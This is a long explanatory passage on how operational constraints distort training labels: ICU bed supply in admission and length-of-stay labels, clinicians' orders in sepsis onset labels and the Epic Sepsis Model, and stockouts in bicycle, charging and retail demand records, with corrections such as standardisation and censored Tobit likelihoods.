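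Once a developer knows that beds affect the label, a simple correction is to predict what would happen if every patient faced the same supply of beds. Suppose staff admit equally sick patients 40% of the time when beds are free and 30% when the unit is full. Hospital A is full 80% of the time and hospital B 20%. The recorded admission rates are then:

A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32%

B: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 40% = 38%

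A model whose inputs distinguish the hospitals will learn these two rates. With an alert threshold of 35%, it would raise an alert for a patient at B but not for an equally sick patient at A, where beds are harder to get.

The general formula shows where the error comes from. Let Y be 1 if the patient is admitted, X the features and C the state of the unit. Then

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, C = free) · P(C = free | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, C = full) · P(C = full | X)

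The two hospitals differ only in how often the unit is free or full. To remove the effect of this difference on the scores, the developer adds the state of the unit at the time of each past decision as a feature and trains the model. When scoring new patients, the developer sets this feature to "free" for everyone, whatever the true state. The model then estimates P(Y = 1 | X, C = free), which is 40% at both hospitals. Setting the feature to "full" would give 30% at both. Using the true state would be a mistake, because a patient's score would drop as soon as someone else took the last bed.

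This correction requires the data to record the right operational factor. An empty bed is not available without a nurse to staff it, and some units can make room by discharging a patient early. Harris and colleagues found 92 patients who were admitted promptly although no bed had been free when staff assessed them. If the record of capacity is inaccurate, the model will correct for only part of the effect.

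Whether the unit is full must also be unrelated to any illness that the features miss. Suppose an epidemic fills hospital A with patients who are sicker in ways the features do not show. Staff would admit 50% of them if beds were free, but admit only 40% because the unit is full. On quiet days, staff also admit 40% of A's ordinary patients. The admission rate is therefore the same whether or not the unit is full, and the model learns no effect of free beds. It predicts 40% for A, although 48% of A's patients would have been admitted if beds had always been free.

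Each kind of patient must also appear in the data both when the ICU has free beds and when it is full. If hospital A were always full, the model would have to extrapolate from hospital B to predict how A's staff would behave with free beds. The other features must not depend on bed availability. For example, if ward nurses measure vital signs more often when the ICU is full, the number of measurements will still carry information about capacity after the developer has set the bed feature to a fixed value.

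Even if all of these assumptions hold, standardising gives the chance of admission when a bed is free, not severity itself. That chance depends partly on doctors' habits and mistakes. If A's doctors are more cautious than B's, A's patients will still get higher scores. Even when at least two beds were free, a quarter of the British patients whom the assessor had recommended for critical care did not receive it.

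### Treatment time and waiting time in length of stay

Recorded length of stay in intensive care combines the time a patient needs treatment there with the time they spend waiting to leave. *The implications of intensive care unit capacity strain* notes that one source of strain on an ICU is the wards' limited capacity to take patients who are ready to leave.

Patients can also wait at the start of a stay. *Boarding* means keeping an admitted patient in the emergency department until a bed becomes free elsewhere. Janke, Melnick and Venkatesh (2022), in *Hospital Occupancy and Emergency Department Boarding During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found a median boarding time of 6.58 hours in months when a hospital was more than 85% full and 2.42 hours in other months. Four extra hours add only about 4% to a hospital stay of 3.9 days, the average in Kim's data, but would double a four-hour visit to the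 emergency department.

Some waits are much longer. *The association of duration of boarding in the emergency room* reports the following averages for patients who boarded before entering intensive care.

| Time spent boarding | Days in intensive care | Total days, including the emergency department | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 9.5 | 9.6 | 22.5% |
| 6 to 24 hours | 9.8 | 10.4 | 29.1% |
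| Over 24 hours | 10.6 | 14.3 | 37.2% |

Patients who boarded longest had total stays 4.7 days longer than those who boarded for the shortest time, but only 1.1 of those extra days were in intensive care. Those 1.1 days may reflect real differences in severity, either because the long wait made patients worse or because the groups already differed. Length of stay can also understate severity when patients die, since a patient who dies on the second day has a shorter stay than one who recovers over two weeks.

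Crowding can also shorten stays. Kim and colleagues found that patients who had planned surgery spent 12% less time in intensive care when the unit was congested, probably because staff needed their beds. They found no such effect for medical patients from the emergency department. Because a full ICU can shorten treatment for some patients and a full ward can prolong the wait for others, subtracting one average delay would not correct the label.

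A better label would measure the time until the clinical team declares the patient fit to leave. British hospitals had enough information to do this, since Harris and colleagues could separate patients still in active treatment from those who were ready for discharge. Staff may declare a patient ready sooner when they need the bed, but the label would still exclude the days a patient spends waiting for a place elsewhere. Developers also have to check what else affects the recorded time. At the hospitals in Kim's study, more than 60% of discharges took place between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m., so the researchers counted nights instead of hours.

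### Severity defined by treatment or physiology

A developer can require evidence that the patient was in danger instead of correcting the transfer label. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, did this for a model at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They point out that a label counting every transfer also reflects clinicians' judgement, staffing and how full the ICU is. They counted a transfer only if, within 12 hours, the child died, got a breathing tube, started another form of breathing support or received drugs to support the heart and blood pressure. Children who died on the ward without a do-not-resuscitate order also counted. Of 72,419 ward stays, 816 met the definition. The model's AUROC was 0.91 for predictions made 24 hours ahead.

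This definition excludes transfers that happened mainly because a bed was free, but it still misses patients who needed intensive care and could not get in, unless they died. For example, a child who received breathing support on the ward because the ICU was full would count as not having deteriorated. As with e-triage, prompt care can also hide severity. The AUROC may overstate performance, because the main test left out children who were transferred but needed none of these treatments, a group that includes many of the borderline cases.

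Pneumonia research shows that admission to an intensive care unit (ICU) can, by itself, indicate little about how ill a patient is. Marti, Garin and colleagues (2012) reviewed 36 studies in *Prediction of severe community-acquired pneumonia* and found that the share of ICU patients who received intensive treatment ranged from 16% to 100%. They also compiled results for scores that doctors use to judge severity. The table shows how well four of these scores predicted ICU admission and a more direct outcome. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flagged, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it did not flag.

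| Score | Sensitivity and specificity for ICU admission | More direct outcome | Sensitivity and specificity for that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURB-65 | 56%, 74% | Ventilation or drugs to raise blood pressure | 57%, 77% |
| SMART-COP | 79%, 64% | Ventilation or drugs to raise blood pressure | 79%, 68% |
| SCAP | 94%, 46% | Death, ventilation or shock | 92%, 64% |
| PSI | 75%, 48% | A definition that includes death | 92%, 56% |

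All four scores had higher specificity for the more direct outcome. One would expect this if some ICU admissions have little to do with severity, but the results come from different groups of patients, and the change is small for two of the scores. Marti and colleagues also warn of *incorporation bias*, which occurs when a score includes part of the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, some pneumonia criteria include mechanical ventilation as a sign of severity, so they naturally predict an outcome that includes ventilation.

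Treatments depend on operating conditions too, though probably less than transfers do. Malycha, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Protocol describing a systematic review and mixed methods consensus process*, plan to define deterioration by the moment a patient first needs extra organ support. They acknowledge that the decision to start such support varies between clinicians and depends on a hospital's resources. Death and cardiac arrest are easier to define, but they come late, and cardiac arrests are too rare to provide many training cases.

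Vital signs and blood tests depend less directly on the supply of beds, but it matters when staff take them. In the British data, patients' physiology scores worsened by an average of 3.1 points between referral and admission when at least two beds had been free, and by 4.5 points when none had. Severity measured on arrival in intensive care therefore partly reflects the wait for a bed. Measuring every patient at a fixed time after referral would avoid this and include those who never got a bed. However, a model that predicts vital signs from earlier ones may do little more than extend a trend, and a seriously ill patient on oxygen can have a normal reading.

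For most deterioration models, the best available label is probably one that combines death and organ support, counted anywhere in the hospital. It would include a child who receives breathing support on a ward because the ICU is full, whom a label based on ICU transfer would miss.

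## Treatment orders as the label for when sepsis began

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality, so hospitals want models that give early warning. To train one, a developer needs to know when sepsis began in each past case. No monitor or blood test records this target time, so developers reconstruct it from hospital records. Those records largely show what the staff did, such as taking blood cultures to look for bacteria, giving antibiotics, or measuring lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

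Dutta and colleagues compare three definitions that a computer can apply to such records.

| Definition | Main use | What it requires | Recorded onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, from an international group of experts | Research and model development | A culture and antibiotics close together, and worsening organ function | The culture or the antibiotics |
| Adult Sepsis Event, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Public health surveillance | A blood culture, several days of antibiotics, and organ damage | The earliest of these |
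| SEP-1, from Medicare | Reporting on hospital quality | Two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, and organ damage | When both conditions hold |

Developers use treatment orders to date onset in different ways. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (2026) accepts a culture up to 24 hours after the antibiotic order, or an antibiotic order up to 72 hours after the culture. It also uses a two-point rise in the SOFA score, which rates the function of six organ systems, and dates onset to the earlier order or the rise, whichever came first. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* uses the first order alone. *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026), a dataset of trauma patients, uses the time of the culture, so its finding that sepsis most often began on day 5 shows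 when doctors most often ordered cultures. Even small differences in the definition markedly affect predictive performance, both within and across methods (*Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance within and across methods*, 2024).

### How a late order moves the onset

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department at 8:00 with a urinary infection that has begun to damage her kidneys. The table shows her case on a quiet shift and on a busy one, using invented times.

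| Event | Quiet shift | Busy shift |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse records a fever and a fast heart rate | 8:00 | 8:00 |
| A doctor sees her and orders a culture and blood tests, including lactate | 9:00 | 11:00 |
| She gets her first antibiotic | 9:30 | 11:30 |
| The blood tests show organ damage | 10:00 | 12:00 |
| **Onset under Sepsis-3 or the CDC definition** | 9:00 | 11:00 |
| **Onset under the Medicare definition** | 10:00 | 12:00 |

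All three definitions put the start of her sepsis two hours later on the busy shift, although her illness is the same in both columns. Even the Medicare time, which does not depend on the culture or the antibiotic, depends on the blood tests, because a high lactate can count as organ damage only if somebody measures it.

If a model is trained to predict onset within the next two hours, her 8:00 record would be a positive example on the quiet shift and a negative one on the busy shift. The delay also makes the model look better than it is. An alert at 10:00 comes an hour after the Sepsis-3 onset on the quiet shift but an hour before it on the busy one, so a hospital with slower staff could report longer warning times from the same model.

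Real delays from crowding seem to be much shorter than two hours. Peltan, Bledsoe and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Department Crowding Is Associated With Delayed Antibiotics for Sepsis*, studied 3,572 patients at four hospitals. Antibiotics came 4.0 minutes later for each 10% rise in occupancy, or roughly 20 minutes later in a full department than in a half-full one. The extra delay arose before the patient's first assessment, so cultures and lactate tests probably came later too.

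In *The adverse effect of emergency department crowding on compliance with the resuscitation bundle* (2013), Shin, Jo and colleagues timed each of these steps for 770 severely ill patients in Seoul. Between the least and the most crowded third of arrivals, the median time to antibiotics rose from 2.4 to 2.8 hours and the median time to lactate measurement rose from 1.2 to 1.4 hours. The median time to cultures, which would usually set the Sepsis-3 onset, rose only from 1.2 to 1.3 hours, and the evidence for that difference is weak.

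Neither study recalculated the recorded onset, and both included only patients whom staff eventually recognised as septic. People with vague symptoms may wait longer when the emergency department is full. But on this evidence, crowding would do little harm to a model that predicts sepsis 12 hours ahead.

### When clinicians would have started treatment

The recorded onset may be late even when staff are not busy. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres for *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*. The clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would have started antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% interval 5.3 to 8.8). A model that accurately predicts the Sepsis-3 onset could therefore lead doctors to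 delay antibiotics.

The gap may be shorter than seven hours. The survey used only eight cases, all of them sepsis, whereas clinicians on a ward have to pick such patients out from many others who look similar. Real orders also seem to come later than those in the survey. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that doctors at the University of Michigan's hospital ordered antibiotics a median of 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, although that study combined the CDC and Medicare definitions instead of using Sepsis-3.

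Moving the label earlier trains the model to predict sepsis earlier, but the staff still influence when the label begins. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* uses a public dataset from a 2019 competition, in which the positive labels begin six hours before the recorded onset. With that shift, the woman's labels would begin at 3:00 or 5:00, still two hours apart.

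### The timing test

If staff often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the definition, a model can predict the recorded onset without giving staff any new information. To test for this, Kamran and colleagues scored a model only on predictions it made before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, which they took to be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

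They applied the test to the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-records software, released in 2018. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The data covered 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each hospitalisation, the researchers took the highest score before a cutoff time and checked how well these scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest. Michigan's hospital raised an alert at a score of 6.

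| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance on predictions made before staff had acted. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the criteria, so most of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis early came from hours when a doctor was already investigating or treating the patient.

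The method probably makes the model look somewhat worse than it was. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. A longer stay gives a patient more chances to get a high score, which would lower the 0.62. This difference in time may also explain part of the further fall to 0.47, because the earlier cutoff left patients with sepsis with even fewer scores. Kamran and colleagues attribute that fall to both the model's reliance on the orders and the smaller amount of data early in a stay.

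### Leaking features and a label that records suspicion

Two faults can make a sepsis model depend on the staff's suspicion, and one is in the features. The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so prescribing them raised the patient's score. Even without prescriptions, a model can learn a great deal from the pattern of care. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only demographic and administrative data and the first day's charges, with no test results or vital signs. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used full medical records.

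The other fault is in the label, so removing features cannot correct it. Suppose doctors at a hospital always take cultures from patients with a high fever but often miss sepsis in elderly patients who are cold and confused. A model trained there on vital signs alone will still learn to associate sepsis with fever and not with a low temperature, because the records show few sepsis cases with a low temperature.

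Kamran and colleagues' results help to separate the two faults. They built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the timing test, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The 0.06 difference between the falls roughly measures how much Epic's model gained from using orders as inputs. The comparison model's own fall must have another cause. Early in the stay, it had less information and fewer chances to give a high score, and patients may have looked less ill. Because the label placed onset after the first order in most cases, both models had received credit for predictions made in the later, easier hours.

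The timing test cannot detect the bias in the imaginary hospital, because the model there flags a feverish patient before the doctor orders a culture. Any model that perfectly predicts whom the doctors are about to test and treat will pass, whether or not the doctors choose the right patients.

### Version 2 of the Epic model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a critic who objected that Epic's earlier definition of sepsis relied only on billing codes. Version 2 is instead trained to predict sepsis onset as defined by Sepsis-3, and each health system can train it on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used version 1.

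Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions before the Sepsis-3 onset, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The drop in AUROC between the two was no more than about 0.03 at any system. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the system.

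The contrast with version 1's 0.47 exaggerates the improvement because the two studies covered different patients. Kamran and colleagues studied only people admitted to hospital, while Wong and colleagues included everyone who came to the emergency department, and a model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia. When Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at nine hospitals in and around Boston, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 among all 198,494 visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

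Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 on their own patients, which makes the comparison fairer. Version 1's AUROC before the Sepsis-3 onset ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better in every system, even when they counted only predictions made before the first order, so the improvement is real and version 2 depends much less on the doctor having already acted. It still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

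Dutta and colleagues obtained similar results under the timing test, with one exception. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they excluded predictions made after the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order. Precision, averaged over all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 under the same lactate exclusion. A change in the mix of patients could explain both changes, since dropping many low-risk patients makes ranking harder and makes each alert more likely to be right. The paper concludes that there was no significant loss of performance, but the lactate result deserves more attention.

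The comparison across definitions gives some evidence that version 2 detects illness and not only doctors' intentions. Its AUROC was 0.94 for the Medicare definition, whose onset does not depend on a culture or an antibiotic, and 0.85 for the CDC definition, which requires both. However, the Medicare definition relies on vital signs and blood results, which the model receives as inputs, so that outcome may be easier to predict.

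### Patients whom nobody tested

Under Sepsis-3, a patient without a culture and antibiotics is not counted as having sepsis, however ill they are. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore left out cases that staff never treated. This is a form of the selective-labels problem, and it affects the alerts that would be most useful. If version 2 flagged a septic patient whom every doctor had overlooked, the evaluation would count the alert as a false alarm.

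Alerts can also lead to the sepsis labels that make them count as correct. When a doctor responds to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics, a patient whose organ function is worsening for another reason can meet the definition of sepsis. Doctors in Wong's four systems saw the alerts. The researchers reply that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 was introduced, and that version 1 had already been sending alerts. Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from staff and still found an AUROC of 0.89, so this effect is unlikely to account for most of the model's accuracy.

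Operational factors such as supply shortages can remove cases from the label. From July 2024, American hospitals ran short of blood culture bottles. In *Intended and Unintended Consequences of a Blood Culture Bottle Shortage*, Kusnik, Teran Plasencia and colleagues (2026) found that the median number of cultures at a large Nebraska medical centre fell from 1,846 to 1,205, while mortality did not change. *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction* reports that hospital limits on cultures were associated with fewer detected bloodstream infections.

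Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2026), in *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?*, reviewed samples of sepsis cases from two Nebraska hospitals. Before the shortage, 5 of 628 patients had no blood culture within a day of their antibiotics, compared with 11 of 112 during it. All 16 had clinical signs of sepsis, though a few turned out to have another illness. Leaving out the culture rarely harmed them, because most had an infection that doctors could identify in another way, such as from urine. But the CDC definition requires a blood culture, so it would miss them. Wong's version of Sepsis-3 accepts a culture of any body fluid, so it would still include many of them.

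One of Wong's four health systems, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, collected its data in August and September 2024, during the shortage. Its recorded rate of sepsis was similar to that of earlier years, so any effect of the shortage there was probably small.

Physicians would have to read the records of patients who had high scores but no orders to find out whether version 2 detects sepsis that doctors miss. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 randomly chosen records to confirm that their definitions worked as intended. At the rate of sepsis they recorded, that sample would contain about one case.

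## Sales, bicycle trips and charging sessions as labels for demand

A bicycle-sharing company wants to know how many people will want a bicycle at each station tomorrow, but its records only show how many people took one. Yang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model*, call the first quantity real demand and the second observed demand. Charging stations have the same problem, and so does a bakery that sells out of bread. If D is demand and C is capacity, the record is

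Y = min(D, C)

Sales, bicycle trips and charging sessions are the easiest confounded proxy labels to work with. Operators often log the capacity limit, whereas a hospital's yes-or-no record of admitting a patient doesn't show it. The record matches demand when demand stays below capacity and is too low when demand exceeds it. The main complication is that disappointed customers may go to another station or buy another product, which makes the record for that station or product too high.

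### Five days at one station

Suppose a station has 10 bicycles, each of which can be rented once a day. Over five days, 8, 12, 10, 15 and 5 people want one. The station records 8, 10, 10, 10 and 5 trips, an average of 8.6 a day, although average demand is 10.

An analyst might delete the three days on which the bicycles ran out as unreliable. The remaining values, 8 and 5, average 6.5, which is even further from the truth because the deleted days were the busiest. Replacing the deleted values with the average of the other days also gives 6.5. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility Through Censored Gaussian Processes* (Gammelli, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) cites several bicycle-sharing studies that used one of these two methods.

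A second station with the same demand but 15 bicycles would record the true average of 10, so a model given the station's name would predict higher demand there.

### The censored likelihood

A day when the bicycles ran out still shows that at least 10 people wanted one. The Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, uses this information.

The simplest version assumes that daily demand follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In practice, μ depends on features such as the weather. The *likelihood* measures how well a given μ and σ explain the records, and fitting the model means finding the values that make it as large as possible. Each day contributes one factor:

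- On an ordinary day, demand is known to be y, so the factor is the density of the distribution at y, which is (1/σ)·φ((y − μ)/σ). Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution.
- On a capped day, demand is only known to be at least c, so the factor is the probability of that, which is 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If the days are independent, the likelihood is the product of these factors. The table compares two possible means for the five days, with σ set to 4.

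| Factor | Mean of 8.6 | Mean of 10.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Density at 8 | 0.099 | 0.078 |
| Density at 5 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| Probability of at least 10 (counted three times) | 0.363 | 0.579 |
| Product | 0.00031 | 0.00053 |

The higher mean fits the two quiet days less well but the three capped days much better, so its likelihood is about 1.7 times as large. The best fit has a mean of about 10.8 and a standard deviation of about 4.1. This mean is closer to the true average than 8.6 or 6.5, though with only five days that is partly luck.

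### What the method has to know and assume

Fitting the Tobit model requires knowing which days were capped. Daily totals do not always show this, because a station can be empty at 8 a.m. and full again by noon. Wang, Gu and colleagues (*FreshRetailNet-50K*, 2025) found that the share of products out of stock at a Chinese fresh-food retailer rose from under 2% after the 6 a.m. delivery to 26% by 8 p.m. They published hourly sales with verified stockout labels because the usual public datasets for sales forecasting lack them. In those datasets, zero sales can mean either that nobody wanted the product or that there was none to buy.

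Yang and colleagues do not need such labels. They treat parked bicycles and scooters as a queue waiting for riders, and use the vehicles' "survival times" to work out how often riders arrive. Their method instead assumes that riders and vehicles arrive independently at random.

The Tobit model also has to assume a shape for the distribution of demand above the cap. If we assumed an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of very busy days, the same likelihood method would estimate a mean of 21.5 in the five-day example instead of 10.8. That shape is implausible for a bicycle station, but it can't be ruled out from the records because they contain no values above 10. Yang and colleagues warn that Tobit-type models may work less well when supply is short for so long that most records are capped.

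A further assumption is that supply is unrelated to demand among days with the same features. Chen, Jin and Qin (2026), in *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, show what can happen if a manager sets stock using an unrecorded forecast. In their example, daily demand for an item is either zero or one. The item is in stock on 40% of days, and a customer wants it on half of those. On the other 60%, the shelf is empty.

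If the days when the shelf was empty were like the others, a customer wanted the item on half of all days. But the manager may have left the shelf empty because a quiet day was forecast. Suppose the odds that a customer wants the item can differ between empty and stocked days by up to a generous factor of 11. The share of days when a customer wanted the item could then be anywhere from 25% to 75%. With the costs in the example, the shop should order the item at 75% but not at 25%, and more records of the same kind would not settle whether to order it.

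### Tests on bicycles, charging stations and groceries

Gammelli and colleagues tested the censored likelihood on 379 days of rentals from Donkey Republic, a bicycle-sharing company in Copenhagen. They combined 32 pick-up points into three areas and predicted daily rentals from the date and the weather. All their models were Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to many possible curves through the data.

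The true demand was unknown, so the researchers treated the recorded rentals as the truth. They then reduced the figures for days when an area had run out of bicycles at some point, which was 20% to 40% of days. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in rentals per day for the first area.

| Reduction on capped days | Ordinary model | Model without the capped days | Censored model |
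|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.31 | 9.03 | 8.73 |
| 50% | 10.07 | 9.03 | 8.44 |
| 90% | 13.14 | 9.03 | 9.04 |
| 100% | 14.03 | 9.03 | 9.28 |

The censored model did best when the reduction was moderate. At a 100% reduction, capped days are recorded as zero, and knowing that demand was at least zero doesn't help. Dropping the capped days did much less harm than in the five-day example, probably because most days remained and the model could use the date and weather to estimate demand on the missing ones.

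The test is somewhat artificial. A real cap removes the most rentals on the busiest days, whereas the researchers reduced every capped day by the same percentage. The rentals they treated as true demand were also too low if some customers had been unable to rent on those days. In a second test, on taxi pickups near New York's LaGuardia airport, the censored model performed best in nearly every setting. In central Manhattan, where demand was more regular, dropping the capped periods worked about as well.

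*Mind the Gap* (Hüttel, Rodrigues and Pereira, 2023) made the capping more realistic. It used location data from 32,664 combustion-engine cars in and around Copenhagen to simulate where and when they would have charged if they had been electric. The simulation included the city's actual charging stations, so it gave both the true demand and the part that the stations could serve.

They compared several versions of a neural network. Some use *quantile regression*, which predicts the levels that demand will stay below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, so it does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. The censored version compares each record with the predicted level or the cap, whichever is lower, so it does not penalise a prediction for being above the cap. The table shows the results when about 5% of the city's cars are electric. The loss measures error against true demand, and lower is better.

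| Rule at the charging station | Hours with capped demand | Loss, ordinary quantile model | Loss, censored quantile model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers queue for a plug | 16.4% | 0.680 | 0.681 |
| No queue, three-hour limit | 56.9% | 0.763 | 0.736 |
| No queue, no time limit | 70.5% | 0.894 | 0.765 |

The correction made no difference when drivers were willing to wait, since the stations eventually served most of them. When drivers left rather than wait for an occupied plug, the correction reduced the loss by about 4% with the three-hour limit and by 14% with no time limit.

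Hüttel and colleagues also simulated a company that sees only its own share of the city's charging. With a 10% share, the censored model again had a lower loss than the ordinary one (2.64 against 3.12), but the range that should have contained true demand 90% of the time did so only 39% of the time. A company with so small a share should not rely on such a model's uncertainty estimates.

The grocery data cover 863 products in 898 stores from March to June 2024 and include real shortages. Wang, Gu and colleagues estimated what customers would have bought while a product was out of stock, then trained forecasting models on the completed data. With one widely used type of neural network, forecasts based on raw sales were 7.37% too low overall. Forecasts based on the completed data were 0.6% to 2.8% too high, depending on how the researchers estimated the missing demand.

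The correction worked best for popular products. For slow sellers, the raw forecasts were only 1.7% too low, and some corrected ones were as much as 9% too high. The researchers could check the forecasts only for periods without stockouts, so their accuracy at the busiest times is unknown. They also count it as a success when estimated demand is uncorrelated with stockouts, which is a doubtful standard because high demand causes stockouts, so true demand should be higher when they occur.

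### Customers who switch to another station or product

*How does Bike Absence Influence Mode Shifts Among Dockless Bike-Sharing Users* (2025) notes that people who find no bicycle may give up or walk to another pick-up point. Suppose 15 people want a bicycle at station A, which has 10, and 12 people want one at station B, which has 20. Of the five who find A empty, four walk to B and one gives up. The records show 10 trips at A and 16 at B.

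An ordinary model would estimate that B needs more bicycles than A, although A has more customers. The Tobit model would give a higher estimate for A but still count all 16 trips at B as B's own demand, because B never ran out.

Rodrigues (2025), in *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling*, extends the Tobit model to deal with this. Rodrigues also worked on the Donkey Republic and Copenhagen charging studies. The new model estimates demand at all stations together, in these steps:

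1. It calculates unmet demand at each station as max(f − u, 0), where f is the station's estimated demand and u is its supply.
2. It divides the unmet demand among the other stations, giving more to nearby ones. The weight for a station at distance d is exp(−d²/ℓ²), where ℓ reflects how far people will go. Some of the demand can go to a "sink", which represents people who give up.
3. It can repeat these steps for people who find the next station empty too.
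4. It applies the Tobit likelihood to each record, using the station's own demand plus the demand it received from elsewhere.

In the example, the model would compare B's record of 16 with 12 + 4. For products in a shop, d measures how different two products are instead of how far apart they are. The method requires data on how much supply there was, whereas the Tobit model for bicycles required only data on which days were capped.

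Rodrigues tested the model on daily sales of two vegetables, hourly trips from four New York bicycle stations and simulated car charging in nine parts of Frederiksberg, in Copenhagen. The shortages were artificial in all three. The table shows how well each model recovered true demand in the training data, measured by R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The new model's figures are for the version with a fixed ℓ.

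| Model | Vegetables | Bicycles | Car charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.469 | 0.805 | 0.407 |
| Censored | 0.499 | 0.769 | 0.447 |
| Censored, with switching | 0.657 | 0.885 | 0.562 |
| Trained on true demand | 0.726 | 0.984 | 0.965 |

For bicycles, the censored model did worse than the ordinary one. Rodrigues suggests this was because the censored model ignored riders who had switched stations. Correcting for capping alone can therefore make estimates worse.

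The bicycle test favours the new model, because Rodrigues moved the disappointed riders between stations by the same process that the model assumes and gave the fixed version the true value of ℓ. A version that learned ℓ did almost as well. The charging data are a harder test because they came from a separate simulation of individual drivers. On these data, the new model remained far from the results possible with true demand. In a smaller test with two bicycle stations, it recovered past demand better than the censored model but was no better at predicting new data.

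Shops often don't know when a product sold out, which makes it harder to trace customers' switching to other products. Wang, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution*, consider a vending machine whose owner counts the stock only when refilling it. In their example, with three products and eight customers, 1,680 sequences of choices lead to the same final count. These sequences are not equally likely, because a product that sells out early changes the options for every later customer. Earlier methods that calculated the likelihood exactly could handle only two or three sold-out products at a time.

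Wang, Jiang and Chen reduced the calculation to a single integral for each period between refills, and estimated demand for 2,000 products in under ten minutes. They also ran simulations with ten products, half of which sold out in a typical period. The ordinary method, which ignores stockouts, had an error of 31% with 200 periods of data and 30% with 500. The new method's error was 3.7% with 200 periods and 2.2% with 500.

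The new method assumes that when a product sells out, its customers divide among the remaining options in proportion to their existing popularity. The simulated customers did exactly this, but real customers might not, since someone who finds the lettuce sold out is more likely to buy rocket than milk, even if milk is more popular.

### How low use justifies low supply

A company that sets supply according to recorded use can make a shortage worse. Suppose the manager of the ten-bicycle station sets the number of bicycles each week to the previous week's average daily use, rounded to the nearest whole number, while daily demand stays at 8, 12, 10, 15 and 5.

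| Week | Bicycles | Average recorded trips | Days below the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 6.6 | 1 |

The station then stays at seven bicycles and turns away 17 of the 50 people who want one each week. The forecast looks reasonable every week because it roughly matches the trips that follow. A margin of 20% above average use would have kept the station at ten bicycles, but the operator would never have learned that it needed 15 on some days. As supply falls, fewer days stay below the cap, which also leaves fewer uncensored observations for fitting the Tobit model.

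Wang, Gu and colleagues describe the same cycle in shops. A store that sells out of strawberries at 11 a.m. might record 100 sales when customers wanted 200. If it forecasts demand from those sales, it orders too few again.

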